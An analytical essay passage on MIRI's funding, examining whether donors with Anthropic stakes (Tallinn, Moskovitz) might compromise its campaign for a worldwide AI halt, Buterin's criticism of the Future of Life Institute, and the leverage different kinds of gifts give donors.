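In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124M in its first major investment round. Tallinn led the round and Moskovitz took part, though the company did not say how much either invested. Tallinn also joined the next round, which raised $580M.

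These early investments may now be worth far more than everything MIRI has ever received. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, and on 26 October Anthropic (2026) filed to list its shares on the Nasdaq. At June's valuation, a 0.01% stake would be worth $96.5 million, or about 12 times the $8 million that MIRI expected to spend in 2026. It is unclear how much Tallinn and Moskovitz still own, and whether they would keep the profit or give it away.

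MIRI's campaign directly threatens this investment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a plan to use AI to build ever better AI, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. MIRI wants an international agreement that would stop Anthropic and its rivals from doing this.

### Could these investments compromise MIRI?

A donor who owns part of an AI company might hope that MIRI will go easy on it. MIRI's leaders might also do so without being asked, by saving their harshest criticism for other companies. This would be hard to detect, since MIRI can always find good reasons to criticise OpenAI. But MIRI's main demand is a worldwide halt with no exception for Anthropic, which would be a strange demand if it were trying to protect these investments.

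Donors can also shape a field by choosing whom not to fund. Some people who share MIRI's fears accuse Open Philanthropy of refusing to fund anyone who tries to stop the AI companies. They point to Moskovitz's investment, and to friendships between Open Philanthropy's staff and people at Anthropic, which may affect judgement more than money does.

MIRI's history only weakly supports this charge. The timing fits, since Open Philanthropy's last grant ran out some months after Moskovitz invested. But MIRI was not yet campaigning for a halt, and there were other good reasons not to renew the grant. Moskovitz then gave MIRI $10M in early 2026, when its campaign was bigger than ever, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the charge were true.

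A broader worry is that critics of AI will come to depend on the industry's success. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, assuming Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is therefore starting to depend on how much those companies are worth.

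Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees also plan to donate. If MIRI took their money, it would be campaigning to halt the company that had made its donors rich. A halt would presumably reduce how much they could give, so MIRI would lose income if its campaign succeeded. It could decline such gifts, but then it would have less money than groups that accept them.

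### The case that these donors are not protecting their investments

Tallinn says he invested in AI companies because he feared the technology. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", reasoning that any shares he bought could not go to a careless investor.

Tallinn also had doubts about Anthropic from the start. He liked the idea of a company focused on safety but thought another competitor might speed up the race. Instead of taking a seat on its board, he argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former executive director, who had moved to Open Philanthropy. Tallinn had met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, through MIRI, so the personal ties between MIRI, its funders and Anthropic's people are older than the company.

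By 2023 Tallinn had concluded that his plan had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he wanted governments to limit the computing power companies could use to train new models. He still considered Anthropic the most careful of the leading companies, but he told Semafor that he was "not sure if anyone should be" doing such dangerous work. A limit on computing power is close to what MIRI now proposes, and it would probably make his shares less valuable.

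As a shareholder, Tallinn has little power to slow Anthropic down. According to Mowshowitz, a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. So if he wants a halt, paying for a campaign is one of the few ways he can still promote one.

The simplest explanation for the gifts to MIRI is that Tallinn and Moskovitz care more about the danger than about their shares. It is also possible that they wanted a reputation for responsibility and still expected to keep their profits, since Bourgon himself thought that campaigning was very unlikely to succeed. But Moskovitz does not seem to have said anything publicly about his gift, which would be odd if he had made it to improve his reputation. The gifts are good evidence that neither man wants to silence MIRI, but they don't show whether MIRI's leaders hold back to keep the donors happy.

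### Did a few donors manufacture the concern about AI?

Some critics of the AI safety movement, including the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, argue that a few rich donors manufactured much of the public concern about AI. In their view, the donors pay for research groups, campaigns and journalism that repeat the same warning, and the public mistakes one small network for many independent voices.

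The network is small. Tallinn has funded MIRI, helped start the Future of Life Institute, and pays for most of SFF's grants. One recommender in SFF's 2021 round, who was not an effective altruist, complained that the movement's relationships and ways of thinking had strongly influenced the decisions, and that most of the money went to groups with effective altruism in their branding.

But MIRI held its views on AI risk before Tallinn and Open Philanthropy funded it, and it helped persuade them to take the danger seriously. Semafor reports that Tallinn was sceptical about the danger from AI until his long conversation with Yudkowsky in 2009. Open Philanthropy's staff said that talking to MIRI had helped persuade them to investigate AI risk, years after Karnofsky had rejected MIRI's approach.

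MIRI also began campaigning when donors were giving it very little. If donors had been funding MIRI to spread alarm, they would presumably have given it more.

The charge that donors influence MIRI is more convincing when it concerns how much MIRI says rather than what it believes. Donors did not create MIRI's beliefs, but they decide how many people it can employ to spread them. The public hears more from MIRI than it would if Moskovitz had spent his $10M on something else.

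However, advocates on every side of an issue need money, and AI companies have large lobbying budgets. The amount donors spend on a warning is also not evidence for or against it. The heads of several leading AI companies also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Critics sometimes answer that the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, but Anthropic's filing doesn't fit that theory well. Mowshowitz reads the filing as mentioning existential risk only briefly and playing down the danger so that Anthropic sounds like a normal company.

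Adding up donations to the whole field can also mislead people about any one organisation in it. The Future of Life Institute raised roughly $500M by selling a single gift of cryptocurrency, about 15 times what MIRI spent from 2021 to 2025. Redwood Research runs on a $36M grant from Coefficient Giving, a grant larger than MIRI's spending over those five years.

### What can a donor do when a recipient turns to politics?

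The Future of Life Institute's windfall came from Vitalik Buterin, one of MIRI's two large donors of 2021. In March 2026 he publicly criticised how the institute had used the money.

The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent Buterin a huge number of their tokens without asking, so they could use his name in their marketing. Malwa (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*, reports that he sold what he could and gave half of the rest to the institute, which had shown him a plan covering all the major risks to humanity. He expected it to get between $10M and $25M for the tokens, because so few people were trading them.

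The institute later made cultural and political campaigning its main method. By Buterin's account, its leaders thought that AI was advancing so fast that they had to act aggressively to counter the industry's lobbying. He had several objections:

- Rules that make AI models refuse dangerous requests are fragile, because users can get around them.
- The same reasoning could lead to a ban on open-source AI, and then to support for one "good-guy" company that dominates the world.
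- Governments usually exempt their own national security agencies from restrictions on dangerous technology, although these agencies are often a source of the danger.

He did praise the institute's research on how to avoid concentrations of power, and a declaration on AI that it had helped to promote across political and national divides.

Malwa reports no comment from Buterin about MIRI, so we can only guess what he thinks of its campaign. The two cases are similar in that he gave to both organisations in the same year and both later turned to politics. His fear of one dominant company would apply less to MIRI, which wants to stop every company. But a worldwide halt would give governments much more power to monitor computing, and MIRI would have to explain how to prevent those governments from continuing to develop AI in secret.

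The case also shows how little a donor can do after giving money without conditions. Buterin raised his concerns with the institute several times before going public, but he could not take the tokens back. He could only argue, embarrass the institute and decide not to give again.

### How much leverage does each kind of gift give?

A donor has the most leverage over MIRI when MIRI hopes for more of the donor's money and will need it soon. The kinds of gift MIRI has received differ a lot in how much leverage they give the donor.

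| Gift | Example | What the donor can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Large unrestricted gift | Moskovitz, $10M (2026), apparently without conditions | Refuse to give again, or criticise MIRI publicly |
| Time-restricted gift | Anonymous investor, $15.6M (2021) | The same, since MIRI already holds the money |
| Matching pledge | Tallinn through SFF, up to $1.6M (2025) | Keep any part that other donors fail to match |
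| Many small gifts | About 350 donors, $1.8M (2025) | Very little alone, but a lot if many stop at once |

Moskovitz's leverage comes mainly from the possibility that he will give again. At the fundraiser's average of about $5,150 per donor, MIRI would need another 1,940 donors to replace $10M, more than five times as many as gave in December 2025. Its leaders therefore have a clear reason to stay on good terms with him. But his first gift covers more than a year of spending, which makes them less dependent on a second.

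A charity can usually keep an unrestricted gift once it arrives, but after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, some charities lost grants from its Future Fund to clawbacks. One person quoted in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* expects no clawbacks of gifts from Anthropic's staff, even if the AI industry collapses, because the staff earned their shares legitimately.

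The investor who made the time-restricted gift of 2021 gained almost no influence over MIRI's strategy from it. MIRI was a research institute when it received the gift, but it could keep spending the money after changing direction in 2023 because the restriction covered only the pace of spending.

Tallinn's matching pledge gave other donors some of his leverage over MIRI. In the last week before the deadline, a single donor offering the $1.1M that MIRI still needed would have decided whether it received nearly $2.2M, and could have asked for something in return, though there is no sign that anyone did. The pledge also gave MIRI a strong reason to spend December raising money, but Tallinn attached no public condition about its research or campaign.

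Small donors can't bargain individually, but MIRI has to keep their attention and show them results they can understand, which may draw it towards popular projects and away from slow or obscure ones. Mowshowitz thinks people do worse work when they constantly have to justify themselves to funders, and he recommends unconditional grants to individuals who have earned a donor's trust. The same argument could apply to MIRI, although a donor who stops asking for justification loses a good way to notice failure.

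He also warns against funding only organisations that are about to run out of money, because this rewards them for putting their best work at risk. MIRI's reserves protect it from donors who disagree with it, because it does not need their next gift soon.
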